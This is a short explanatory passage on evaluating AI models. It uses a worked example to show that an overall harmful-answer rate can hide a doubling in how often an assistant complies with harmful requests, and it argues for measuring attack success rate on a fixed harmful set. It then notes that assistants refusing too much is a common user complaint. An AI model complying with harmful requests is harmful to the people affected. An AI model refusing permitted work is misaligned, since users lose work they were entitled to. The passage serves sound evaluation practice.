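Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the assistant complies with 5% of them, so 0.05% of all requests lead to a harmful answer. Ordinary use then grows until only 0.5% of requests are harmful, while an update raises compliance to 10%. The overall rate is still 0.05%, even though the assistant is now twice as likely to help with a harmful request. Detecting this change requires measuring the attack success rate (ASR) separately on a fixed set of harmful requests.

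Providers' rules can be wrong too, and providers often learn from users' complaints that their assistants refuse too much. Those complaints are a good reason to change a rule and its test openly, but not to let training gradually weaken the rule.
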